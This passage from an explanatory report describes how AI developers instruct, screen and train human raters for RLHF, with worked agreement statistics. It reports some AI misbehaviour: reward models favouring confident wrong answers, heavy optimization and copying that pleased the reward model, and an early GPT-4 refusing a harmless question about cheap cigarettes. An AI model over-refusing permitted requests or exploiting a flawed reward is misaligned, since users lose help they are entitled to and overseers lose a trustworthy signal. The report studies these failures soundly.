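# Rater training, rubrics and labeling guidelines: what makes human judgments of AI outputs more accurate

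## What do raters of AI outputs do, and how is their accuracy measured?

Raters are people whom AI developers pay or recruit to judge what a model has written. A rater may choose the better of two answers to the same question, score a single answer from 1 to 7, or check whether a summary contains a claim that its source lacks. Developers train models on these judgments, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a language model towards the kind of output people preferred. They also use the judgments as test scores to compare models.

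Machines now do a good part of this work. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can train on the result of the check. Language models also serve as judges. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook whose current version dates from September 2026, estimates that one human preference costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while one from a model costs less than a cent. Human raters matter most where no program can verify the answer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public set of human judgments from the chipmaker NVIDIA, give the example of an engaging story, whose pace, plot and creativity can't be checked against a correct answer. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human data as noisy but low in bias, and model judgments as low in noise but high in bias. Whether human data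 is in fact low in bias depends on what kind of mistakes raters make.

### From two answers to a training signal

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) gives one of the most detailed published accounts of the process. It describes training OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts. One prompt is a post in which a 20-year-old man asks for advice before his first ever date. The two will cycle to the beach, and he does not know what to bring. One model's summary mentions the date, the beach and the question of what to bring. Another adds that this is his first date, that they are cycling and that he is nervous.

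A rater who received such a pair first read each summary without the post and wrote down what it seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have cleared up. The rater then compared the two summaries while able to see the post, and marked a 9-point scale that ran from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. The guideline for this comparison listed six qualities in rough order of importance, starting with essence, clarity and accuracy, but gave no fixed rule for trading one against another. In a separate task, raters used a rubric to score summaries one at a time. A summary scored 7 for accuracy if it had no incorrect statements or misleading implications, and could score at most 5 if it made any claim absent from the post, however small.

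The choice then becomes one row of data: the post, the preferred summary and the rejected one. Many thousands of such rows train a reward model, which is a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, *r*, for a prompt and an answer. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

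$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)). If the reward model scores the chosen summary one point above the other, it gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen summary one point below, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so training shifts the scores more strongly toward the rater's choice. The formula includes only which summary the rater chose, so it leaves out the rater's confidence and counts a mistaken choice the same as a correct one.

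In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Stiennon and colleagues found that light optimization produced summaries that raters liked better, but under heavy optimization, the summaries that the reward model scored higher eventually tended to be the ones raters liked less.

Developers can also count raters' choices as a test score instead of training on them. In the Reddit work, raters preferred a small model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time when the model had been trained on human feedback, against 43% for a model ten times its size without that training. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors both to supply training data and to carry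 out the main evaluations. If all 40 shared a preference, such as for long answers, it would raise both the reward and the test score, and neither could be used to detect it. The team did recruit a second group who had produced no training data, but they came from the same vendors.

Data collection has since grown. Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions to build HelpSteer3-Preference, with three to five raters comparing each pair of answers. Each rater scored the pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and explained the score in 10 to 50 words. Raters could search the internet but not use a language model.

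People can intervene at several points in this process. They can rewrite the guideline or the rubric. They can change who rates. Wang and colleagues, for example, required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. They can train raters beforehand, as Stiennon and colleagues did with a paid exercise that immediately showed raters, for some pairs of summaries, which one the researchers had chosen and why. They can also monitor the work in progress, for instance by giving every rater some questions from a shared pool. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, adds another point of intervention, the rule for combining several raters' verdicts, which is applied after the judging but also affects what the reward model learns.

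### Accuracy, agreement and two kinds of error

Accuracy is how often a rater's judgment matches a reference label, the answer treated as correct. Agreement is how often raters match each other. The two figures can be similar. In the Reddit training data, raters matched the researchers' choices about 73% of the time and one another 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement is much easier to report because it doesn't require reference labels.

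Random errors follow no pattern. They include slips, lapses from tiredness, and nearly arbitrary choices between two similar answers. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their rating of an item when they rated it again after a short interval. Extra raters help because independent errors tend to cancel. If three raters are each right 72% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 81% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues took majority votes of three raters on part of their data, and agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. That gain is roughly half of what independent errors would predict. Some pairs may have been hard for everyone, the raters may have shared some errors, and the researchers' own choices were noisy too.

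Systematic errors follow a pattern, which can be specific to one rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed scores from 15 raters in the same OpenAI project and found some who were consistently lenient, others who were mostly severe, and one who kept to the middle of the scale. Using more raters dilutes these individual biases, and statistical models can adjust for them. Errors that raters share are harder to correct, because a vote counts the same mistake several times. Fluency is a likely source of shared error. Elangovan and colleagues cite psychological research in which people more readily judged a statement true when it was easy to process, and warn that raters can mistake a well-written answer for a factual one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that a rater may reward a wrong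 answer for sounding confident.

Inconsistent raters can skew results in one direction as well as add random error. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent raters from existing data. The majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Any smaller panel will flip some close votes by chance, so the shift in the mean is stronger evidence of a skew. If the removed raters' errors had cancelled out, the mean would have stayed roughly the same.

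### Where reference labels come from

The most reliable reference labels come from facts that anyone can check. A sum has one correct answer, and if a prompt requires every sentence to start with the letter g, a short program can check the response. A rater who disagrees with such a label is clearly wrong. But these labels cover the questions for which developers need raters least, and a rater who does well on them may still judge stories or medical advice badly.

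Expert panels make it possible to measure accuracy on questions that take skill, but the result depends on which experts are on the panel. *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?* (Webber, 2012), a talk on the review of documents for lawsuits, describes a real case in which three teams of lawyers judged which documents were relevant. The kappa between any two teams (the chance-corrected measure explained below, on which 1 is perfect) was between 0.15 and 0.24. Legal practice gets around such disagreement by treating the senior lawyer who certifies the documents to the court as the "topic authority". A reviewer who departs from that lawyer's idea of relevance has made an error by definition, so accuracy can be measured, but only as agreement with one lawyer.

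AI developers often do the same with their own judgments. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired raters because they could not do all the comparisons themselves. Coyne calls this the extension model because raters extend the designers' views to new cases. Testing raters against the designers' labels shows how well they do this, but cannot show that the designers are right. The labels are also not very exact. On the pairs that Stiennon and colleagues had judged most often, the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, while raters agreed with them 77% of the time, so the remaining 23% cannot be assumed to be rater mistakes. Where the researchers had discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Coyne also argues that designers' labels are the wrong standard when raters are there to represent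 the views of a population.

A fourth source is the raters' own majority. *The Perfect Victim* (2023), a study of how judges write about victims of sexual violence, scored each rater against the majority of all the raters and reported an average accuracy of 0.72 on broad categories and 0.54 on fine ones. Such scores can identify a rater who often disagrees with the others, but they measure agreement, so an error that most raters make is counted as the correct answer.

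### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement flatters raters when one answer is much more common than the other, because two people who mostly say "acceptable" will often coincide whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two raters judge 100 answers, each calls 90 of them acceptable, and they agree on 86:

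| | B: acceptable | B: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: acceptable** | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| **A: unacceptable** | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two raters would both say "acceptable" by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the answers and both say "unacceptable" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so *p*ₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. In the table, at least one rater rejected 17 answers but both rejected only three of them, which helps explain the low kappa.

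The score depends heavily on how chance agreement is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, also gives a definition that treats each rater as tossing a fair coin, which makes chance agreement 0.5 and gives the same 86 matches a score of 0.72. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* modelled how kappa drops when one answer is common, and found that the drop starts to show once that answer makes up more than about 60% of the cases. Kappa can therefore fall as models improve and bad answers become rare, even if the raters don't change.

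Real data from AI evaluation look much like the worked example. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), two raters labeled 240 AI-written narratives about bushfires. They agreed 90.8% of the time on whether a narrative overstated someone's legal status, but kappa was 0.558. They agreed 52.5% of the time on whether a narrative was responsive at all, with a kappa of 0.122, and the researchers reported no result that relied on that label.

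A high kappa can also overstate how much raters agreed. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for their preference data, using a weighted version that penalizes large differences more than small ones. But they calculated it after keeping only the three most similar ratings of each pair and dropping pairs where those three still differed by more than two points. Agreement among all the original ratings must have been lower.

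Krippendorff's alpha, the other common measure, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it too is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It can be used with any number of raters, even if some of them skipped items, and with categories, ranks or numerical scores.

Neither measure uses a reference label. High agreement can therefore come from shared mistakes as well as from clear instructions and straightforward data, the usual explanation, which *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) gives. Suppose two raters mark ten short factual answers as true or false, and both mistake smooth writing for truth. Six of the answers read smoothly, and three of those are false. Four read awkwardly, and two of those are true. Both raters accept the six smooth answers and reject the four awkward ones, so they agree on all ten and kappa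 is 1. When their labels are checked against an encyclopedia, each rater is right on only five, which is no better than chance.

Webber found a milder version of this in an experiment where two high-school students judged documents from a legal exercise for relevance. When they reviewed a batch again together, their kappa with each other reached 0.992, but each student's kappa with the official labels was about 0.68. A senior lawyer had settled those labels after appeals.

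## How have AI developers instructed, chosen and trained their raters?

One of the earliest published accounts, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), describes a failure. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Freelancers working through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, read each text and picked the best of four summaries. The guideline for Reddit posts had four short points and didn't mention copying. A good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad one included information that wasn't in the text. The researchers also supplied about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves.

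After training on 60,000 human judgments, the summarization model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summary on 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

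Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for why raters preferred copying. The first is that copying is an easy way to be accurate, and they had told raters to penalize inaccuracy. When they checked summaries of 30 Reddit posts and 30 articles themselves, the copying model was accurate on 26 posts and 29 articles, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. But this does not explain why raters preferred copying to what people had written. The second explanation is that some raters looked mainly for copying because checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is true.

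The quality control was poorly suited to catching such a shortcut. Scale taught the task to a few trusted raters, then tested everyone else on items where those raters agreed. If the trusted raters all took the shortcut, other raters who took it would pass. The team also collected judgments while the model was training, so a poor rater's choices could be used to train the reward model before anyone noticed.

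A single line of a guideline could have a large effect. In a related task, where the model continued stories in a happy tone, raters were told to rate sexually explicit text very low. A coding error then reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write only explicit text while the researchers slept. They later suggested letting any rater stop a training run that had gone wrong.

### Closer contact with raters

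Several of the same researchers changed how they dealt with raters when they worked on the Reddit summaries of 2020. Stiennon and colleagues collected large batches of judgments between rounds of training, which left time to check the judgments. They first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few raters and discussed disagreements with them, and only then wrote the guideline for a larger group. For scoring single summaries, they added answers to questions the first raters had asked.

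During paid training, new raters had to reach a minimum speed and a minimum level of agreement with the researchers. After that they could ask questions in a shared chat room, come to office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements with a researcher by video call. The team paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, which weakens the incentive to take shortcuts, and dismissed the lowest performers. To check whether raters' standards were changing, the team included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from one unchanging model in most batches, and tracked how often raters chose the model's. The rate stayed roughly constant.

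Raters agreed with researchers more in 2020 than in 2019, although the raw figures are hard to compare because raters chose among four summaries in 2019 and between two in 2020. A rough correction is to rescale agreement so that guessing scores 0% and perfect agreement scores 100%. In 2019, raters matched researchers on either 38% or 46% of Reddit items (the paper's text and its table differ), where guessing would give 25%, so the rescaled figure is 17% or 28%. On the 2020 training data, they matched 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so the rescaled figure is 46%. The researchers' rescaled agreement with one another was similar in both years (48% in 2019 and 46% in 2020), so the raters' gain probably did not come from an easier task.

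Raters also became less favorable to copied text, at least on Reddit. In 2019 they preferred the first three sentences of a post to its human-written summary 97% of the time, but in 2020 they rated simple copying poorly. The 2020 project used a filtered set of posts, so the two results are not directly comparable.

On news, the new raters still preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary supplied with it. Stiennon and colleagues checked this by hand and generally agreed with the raters. The 2019 raters who seemed to be taking a shortcut may therefore sometimes have been judging weak summaries fairly.

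Despite the close supervision, raters' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the best raters on the easiest. Excluding judgments from raters who agreed less often did not make the reward model more accurate. The benefit of the extra training data seems to have roughly offset the harm from its errors.

### Screening for InstructGPT

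InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project, had to follow almost any written request, and some requests touched on sensitive subjects. Ouyang and colleagues therefore tested candidates before hiring them as raters. The test had four parts:

1. Candidates marked which prompts and answers were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings. The researchers had labeled the same texts and measured how often a candidate agreed with them.
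2. Candidates ranked several model answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
3. Candidates wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that called for care. The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The company could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used these answers to build a team with wide coverage.

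The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on the first two parts and an average of 6 out of 7 on the third, but these were soft cutoffs, and they made the final choice subjectively, without seeing candidates' names. The people they hired were trained, received detailed instructions for each task and could ask questions in a shared chat room.

The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while the second group, who produced no training data and took no test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The gap is larger than the reported margins of error (1.5 and 1.3 points), so this comparison shows no sign that screening made raters agree more. But the test selected people who agreed with the researchers and noticed sensitive content, and agreement among raters measures neither. Controlled tests of screening are better evidence on whether it finds more accurate raters.

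### A guideline that changed between training and testing

InstructGPT's raters had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data. For the final evaluation, the researchers asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The researchers had put off doing this in training because it would have meant deciding when a model should refuse a request.

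Under an exception in the evaluation guideline, raters were to choose the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

Suppose one answer solves most of a user's problem but contains a clear falsehood, and another is accurate but less useful. A rater following the training guideline would choose the first, while a rater following the evaluation guideline would usually choose the second, and both would be applying their instructions correctly. Raters' accuracy can therefore only be measured against a particular version of the guideline. The reward model had learned from judgments made under the earlier version, the training guideline.

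Among its smaller changes, the team dropped a question asking raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. The team replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected class or contained violent content. The guideline also explained its terms with specific cases. For example, if a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer had to correct the false premise, and replying that the reason was "not totally clear" was not enough.

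### Leaving raters to their own intuitions

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in the same year, largely letting raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), raters chatted with a model and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In a separate task, raters tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers thought human feedback was most valuable where people's intuitions are easy to elicit but hard to formalize. They also hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as cost-effective as a smaller one with more checking.

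They did not select raters by the quality of their judgments either. They looked at the raters' writing and conversations with the model instead, because writing was easier to spot-check and they guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge well. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, they focused on the roughly 20 raters who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied.

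The researchers later judged about 320 comparisons themselves and agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time. That is 26% of the way from guessing to full agreement on the scale used above for the OpenAI projects, close to the 2019 result. The researchers called this agreement poor, although they suspected that the sample was harder to judge than the data as a whole.

The data was still useful despite the low agreement. The largest reward model trained on it matched the researchers' judgments slightly more often than the raters did, which can happen when random errors cancel over tens of thousands of comparisons. These reward models also scored 86% on test comparisons that Anthropic had written earlier, while people in another project averaged 75% on the same comparisons.

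Errors that raters share do not cancel in this way. Bai and colleagues told raters that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to check many facts, and raters often preferred replies with web links that did not work. In one of Anthropic's test comparisons, one reply admitted that it did not know how US presidential elections work, and the other confidently explained them but gave the wrong number of electors. The reward models strongly preferred the confident reply. This mistake may come partly from unfamiliar material as well as from raters' habits, because researchers had written both replies and the models had trained only on machine-written text.

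### More instruction and more filtering

NVIDIA moved in the other direction, as it documented in a series of public datasets. For the first, *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 US raters used a guideline that defined every level of every score and included worked examples. Candidates had to pass a course and trial assignments to join, and at least two people reviewed each rating.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe a larger effort in *HelpSteer2*, with about 1,000 raters, at least three of whom scored each answer on five qualities. Each rater scored the two answers to a prompt one after the other, which the team had found improved calibration. Agreement was low at first, so the team and Scale AI clarified how the guideline applied to awkward cases, such as whether coherence depended on earlier turns in the conversation and how to score helpfulness when the request was unclear. They also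 collected up to five ratings per answer and kept the three that agreed most. Scale reviewed the ratings and removed the work of people it did not trust or who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the team dropped prompts where raters still differed by more than two points on helpfulness.

Agreement, measured here by weighted kappa, rose at each stage:

| Quality | At first | After the changes | After the last filter |
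|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

It is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from clearer instructions, because filtering out disagreement raises kappa by itself, and here it discarded about half of all ratings. Filtering could also lower accuracy in some cases, because a rater who spots an error that the others missed looks like an outlier. Another likely cause of the low figures for coherence is that most answers were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, and such lopsided scores lower kappa.

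By 2025 the guideline for HelpSteer3-Preference had become a long document with an explicit order of priorities. Wang and colleagues asked raters to compare overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity. Raters could choose based on length and complexity only when everything else was tied. The guideline also based the strength of a preference on the gap between the two answers' helpfulness scores, so an answer that scored more than two points higher was "much better".

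Worked examples showed raters how to apply the order. In one, a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and the city wrong, and the other names England but gets the date and the city right. Raters had to prefer the first answer because it answers the question, even though it has two errors and the other has one. Other rules kept hard cases away from raters by requiring them to skip any request for medical, legal or financial advice.

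Raters learn from more than the written guideline. Scale AI's raters judged answers to general, science and coding questions, and their preferences clustered around "better". Raters from a second vendor, Translated, judged answers in languages other than English, and their preferences clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its raters, openly or not, to give stronger verdicts. They also note that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between answers.

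It is harder to tell whether such detailed guidance changes what raters pay attention to. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a companion dataset, researchers used a language model to classify the reasons raters wrote for their choices. About 90% of these reasons cited qualities close to those in the guideline, such as correctness, while only 5.9% cited style and 1.4% cited factors such as how closely an answer resembled the prompt. The researchers attribute this to telling raters to focus on substance. But raters who know which reasons count will tend to write those down, and may not notice that a confident tone has swayed them.

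### OpenAI's raters in 2026

Developers of the strongest models still use human raters, on a much larger scale. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full, and rate and criticize the replies. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledges that some gets through. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

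Under the contractors' instructions, replies should not be sycophantic, flattering users or telling them what they want to hear, and should not present ChatGPT as a person. Both faults can make a reply more pleasant to read, and research cited in *HelpSteer2-Preference* had found that sycophantic qualities substantially influence human judgments. Raters may share users' preference for such replies, and the instructions ask them to correct for it. Anthropic's reliance on intuition in 2022 could not have corrected for this preference. Project Lily's raters may also misread what a user wanted because they did not write the request, a difficulty that Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged in 2022.

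A week later, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that some OpenAI projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. Some contractors check the work of others, and both groups ask colleagues for advice in Slack channels. Reviewers may not use AI, including Grammarly and machine translation, and companies have dismissed contractors for breaking this rule. About 40 people on InstructGPT had direct contact with researchers, which would be hard to maintain with more than ten thousand.

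### Why these projects cannot show which method works

Each of these projects changed several things at once, so the results do not isolate the effect of any one measure. Between 2019 and 2020, OpenAI changed its guidelines, its rater training, its contact with raters, the number of options and the timing of data collection. Wang and colleagues attribute the high kappa of HelpSteer3-Preference jointly to recruitment, quality control and filtering.

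Comparing finished datasets does not settle whether detailed instructions help. In a 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same language model, Llama 3 70B, on different datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers. The model trained on HelpSteer2 chose correctly 88.8% of the time. The one trained on Anthropic's data, whose raters got light instructions, scored 73.9%. The one trained on the original HelpSteer scored 66.1%, even though that dataset had a detailed guideline and examples.

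These results do not show that detailed guidelines do harm. The original HelpSteer had only one rater per answer, its answers all came from one model, and its prompts were mostly business tasks. The test was also imperfect, and by 2025 NVIDIA's researchers had stopped relying on it, partly because the formatting of some answers revealed which was correct.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) made a narrower comparison. It had raters judge helpfulness and safety separately, and also collected a single overall preference for answers from the same round. Raters agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% on overall preference. They also agreed with the researchers more often when the questions were separate. The rest of the labeling procedure stayed the same, so separating the questions is a more plausible cause of the higher agreement than any single change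 is of the results in the larger projects. But narrower questions may simply be easier to answer, and someone still has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety.

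## How does an ambiguous guideline turn into systematic error?

No guideline covers every case raters will meet. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what can happen when instructions are underspecified and raters have to rely on their own biases. In one OpenAI experiment, raters ranked possible answers to users who had written about self-harm. Some favored answers that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions.

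A gap like this can reach the finished model in four steps:

1. The guideline is silent or vague about a kind of case, such as a user who may live anywhere in the world.
2. Raters still have to choose, so they fall back on a habit. If most of them live in the same country, they probably share it.
3. Their labels lean in one direction. Answers with the US number win more often than they should.
4. The reward model learns to score such answers highly, and reinforcement learning makes the language model write more of them.

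The hotline case documents the second step. The later steps would follow if nobody corrected the labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes the last step as amplification, because reward models tend to memorize erroneous patterns and training a language model against those models makes the errors worse. A mistake in a small share of the labels can therefore show up in a large share of the language model's answers.

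### Why more raters don't fix it

Suppose five raters each choose the better of two answers, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are right:

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84$$

Now suppose the guideline is unclear on a fifth of the items and raters tend to misread it in the same way, so each is right on only 30% of those items. Swapping 0.7 and 0.3 in the formula gives 0.16, so voting cuts accuracy on these items from 30% to 16%.

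| Raters per item | Right on clear items | Right on misread items | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% | 70% |
| 25 | 98% | 2% | 79% |

Overall accuracy still rises as the developer adds raters, but it can never exceed 80%, because the majority on the misread fifth becomes more reliably wrong. A developer who looked only at the last column would conclude that voting had worked.

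The reversal happens only when most raters get an item wrong. If the misreading lowered each rater's accuracy to 55% instead of 30%, a vote of five would still raise accuracy slightly, to 59%. But mistakes probably do cluster on certain items. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* notes that complex or ambiguous prompts typically produce more disagreement than others.

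Measuring agreement between raters would not reveal the problem in this example. Two raters who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of items, because both are right on 49% and both are wrong on 9%. Two raters who are each right 30% of the time also agree on 58% of items.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows the effect on the reward model. If 70% of the labels favor the better answer, the best-fitting score gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points in that answer's favor. Random error has made the gap smaller than it should be, but the better answer still scores higher. On the misread items, 70% of the labels favor the worse answer, so the gap is 0.85 points in the wrong direction, and collecting more labels only makes the estimate of that wrong value more precise. If the developer trains on majority votes of five instead, the gap grows to about 1.64 points in both cases, which makes the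 reward model more confident both where raters understood the guideline and where they misread it.

### When raters fill a gap in the same way

Vague instructions can also scatter the labels. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe building an OpenAI classifier for sexual, hateful and violent content, among other kinds. They found that imprecise instructions forced raters to use their subjective judgment, and that the inconsistent labels confused the classifier. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful," "harmless" and "honest" each have several meanings, so raters with the same values can still choose differently. (Some disagreement does come from values, and is a separate matter.)

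Scattered labels at least lower agreement, which gives the developer a warning, but they can also harm the models trained on them. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make the models learn spurious cues such as text format. One likely reason is that when labels contradict each other on content, formatting may be among the few features that still predict which answer won.

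Raters are more likely to fill a gap in the same way when one option is easy for everybody. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that raters under time pressure may turn to rules of thumb or superficial features. Every rater can see length, a confident tone or a copied sentence equally well, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected a shortcut of this kind in 2019. A shared background has a similar effect, as the hotline number suggests. Working conditions might too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that they change a rater's state during the work and systematically distort the labels, and that this distortion carries over to the trained model. If the same conditions affected many raters at once, their errors would no longer be independent.

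### How often guidelines are defective

The broadest count of published guidelines is in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (Ruan, Wang and Wan, 2024). The researchers collected 3,233 papers from three leading language-processing conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) held between 2020 and 2022, and a keyword search found 677 that involved human evaluation. They narrowed these to 319 by searching for words such as "guideline," "questionnaire" and "screenshot," then checked by hand for papers about generating text. This left 227 guidelines from 202 papers, only 29.84% of the 677. The guidelines averaged about 248 words.

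Ruan and colleagues sorted defects into eight types. They illustrated them with an invented guideline that asks raters to rank four summaries of film reviews, one written by a person and three by machines:

| Type | Meaning | In the invented guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical issues | Ignores matters such as privacy or cultural sensitivity | Leaves open whether reviewers agreed to the use of their reviews |
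| Unconscious bias | Favors certain results without meaning to | Tells raters that the first summary is the human-written one |
| Ambiguous definition | Describes the task in a way that has several readings | Leaves unclear whether raters judge all four summaries against the reviews, or three against the human-written one |
| Unclear rating | Lacks definitions of the criteria or the points on the scale | Lists relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence without defining them |
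| Edge cases | Has no rule for unusual cases | Has no rule for two equally good summaries |
| Prior knowledge | Assumes that raters know a subject or a tool | Assumes that raters can use a particular labeling program |
| Inflexible instructions | Is needlessly complex or rigid | Has raters score each sentence and combine the scores, even for coherence, which depends on the whole text |
| Others | Has a defect of any other kind | None |

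Four college students coded the guidelines after training and a qualification test on ten examples. Two students coded each guideline independently, and a third settled any disagreements. The researchers reviewed the work daily and sent back any batch below 80% accuracy. The students' average kappa was 0.722.

Of the 227 guidelines reviewed, 175 (77.09%) had at least one defect. Ambiguous definitions and unclear ratings were the most common. One real guideline with both defects asked raters to choose the better image caption, meaning the one that was "more descriptive and/or figurative," and added that this was a subjective judgment. One rater could choose a plain, complete description and another a striking metaphor, and both could claim to have followed the guideline.

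Ruan and colleagues measured how often guidelines had defects (77%), but not how many rating errors the defects caused. Some defects, such as leaving out whether reviewers gave consent, may have no effect on accuracy. Others may matter less than they appear to, because researchers can explain a task to raters in person and publish only a short version. The 77% could also understate the problem, because the study could not cover the roughly 70% of papers that released no guideline. The study also describes academic work, where a guideline of 248 words is normal, and AI developers' guidelines can be far longer.

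The types also differ in the kind of error they can cause. Telling every rater which summary a person wrote biases them all in the same direction. Failing to define "coherence" might produce a shared error if raters make the same wrong assumption about what it means, or disagreement if their assumptions differ.

### Cautious and evasive models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that undesired behavior can arise when raters' instructions are underspecified during the collection of reward model data. The model might give advice on committing a crime in response to an unsafe request, or refuse or hedge excessively in response to a harmless one. For example, when a user asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version refused, saying it couldn't help people obtain "illegal or harmful products." A later version warned about smoking, then suggested discount shops and duty-free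 stores.

OpenAI responded by specifying what it wanted much more precisely. Its staff wrote rubrics that sorted answers into types, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, an answer with disallowed content and a safe answer that was not a refusal. GPT-4 applied the rubrics, and its classifications became an extra reward during training. OpenAI also rewrote some of the conflicting reward model data. The released model responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. That figure reflects all of OpenAI's safety work on the model, so it does not show how much harm the unclear instructions had done. The report also omits the instructions and the share of labels that went wrong, so it is stronger evidence of what OpenAI believed the cause was than of the cause itself.

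Mu and colleagues documented a clearer case. They asked raters to collect four answers to each safety-related prompt and score each answer from 1 to 7. The raters knew OpenAI's content policies, had labeled similar prompts for months, and had detailed scoring rules. For example, a perfect refusal of a prohibited request earned a 7, and an answer with disallowed content earned a 1. Some prompts were safe requests that a model should answer.

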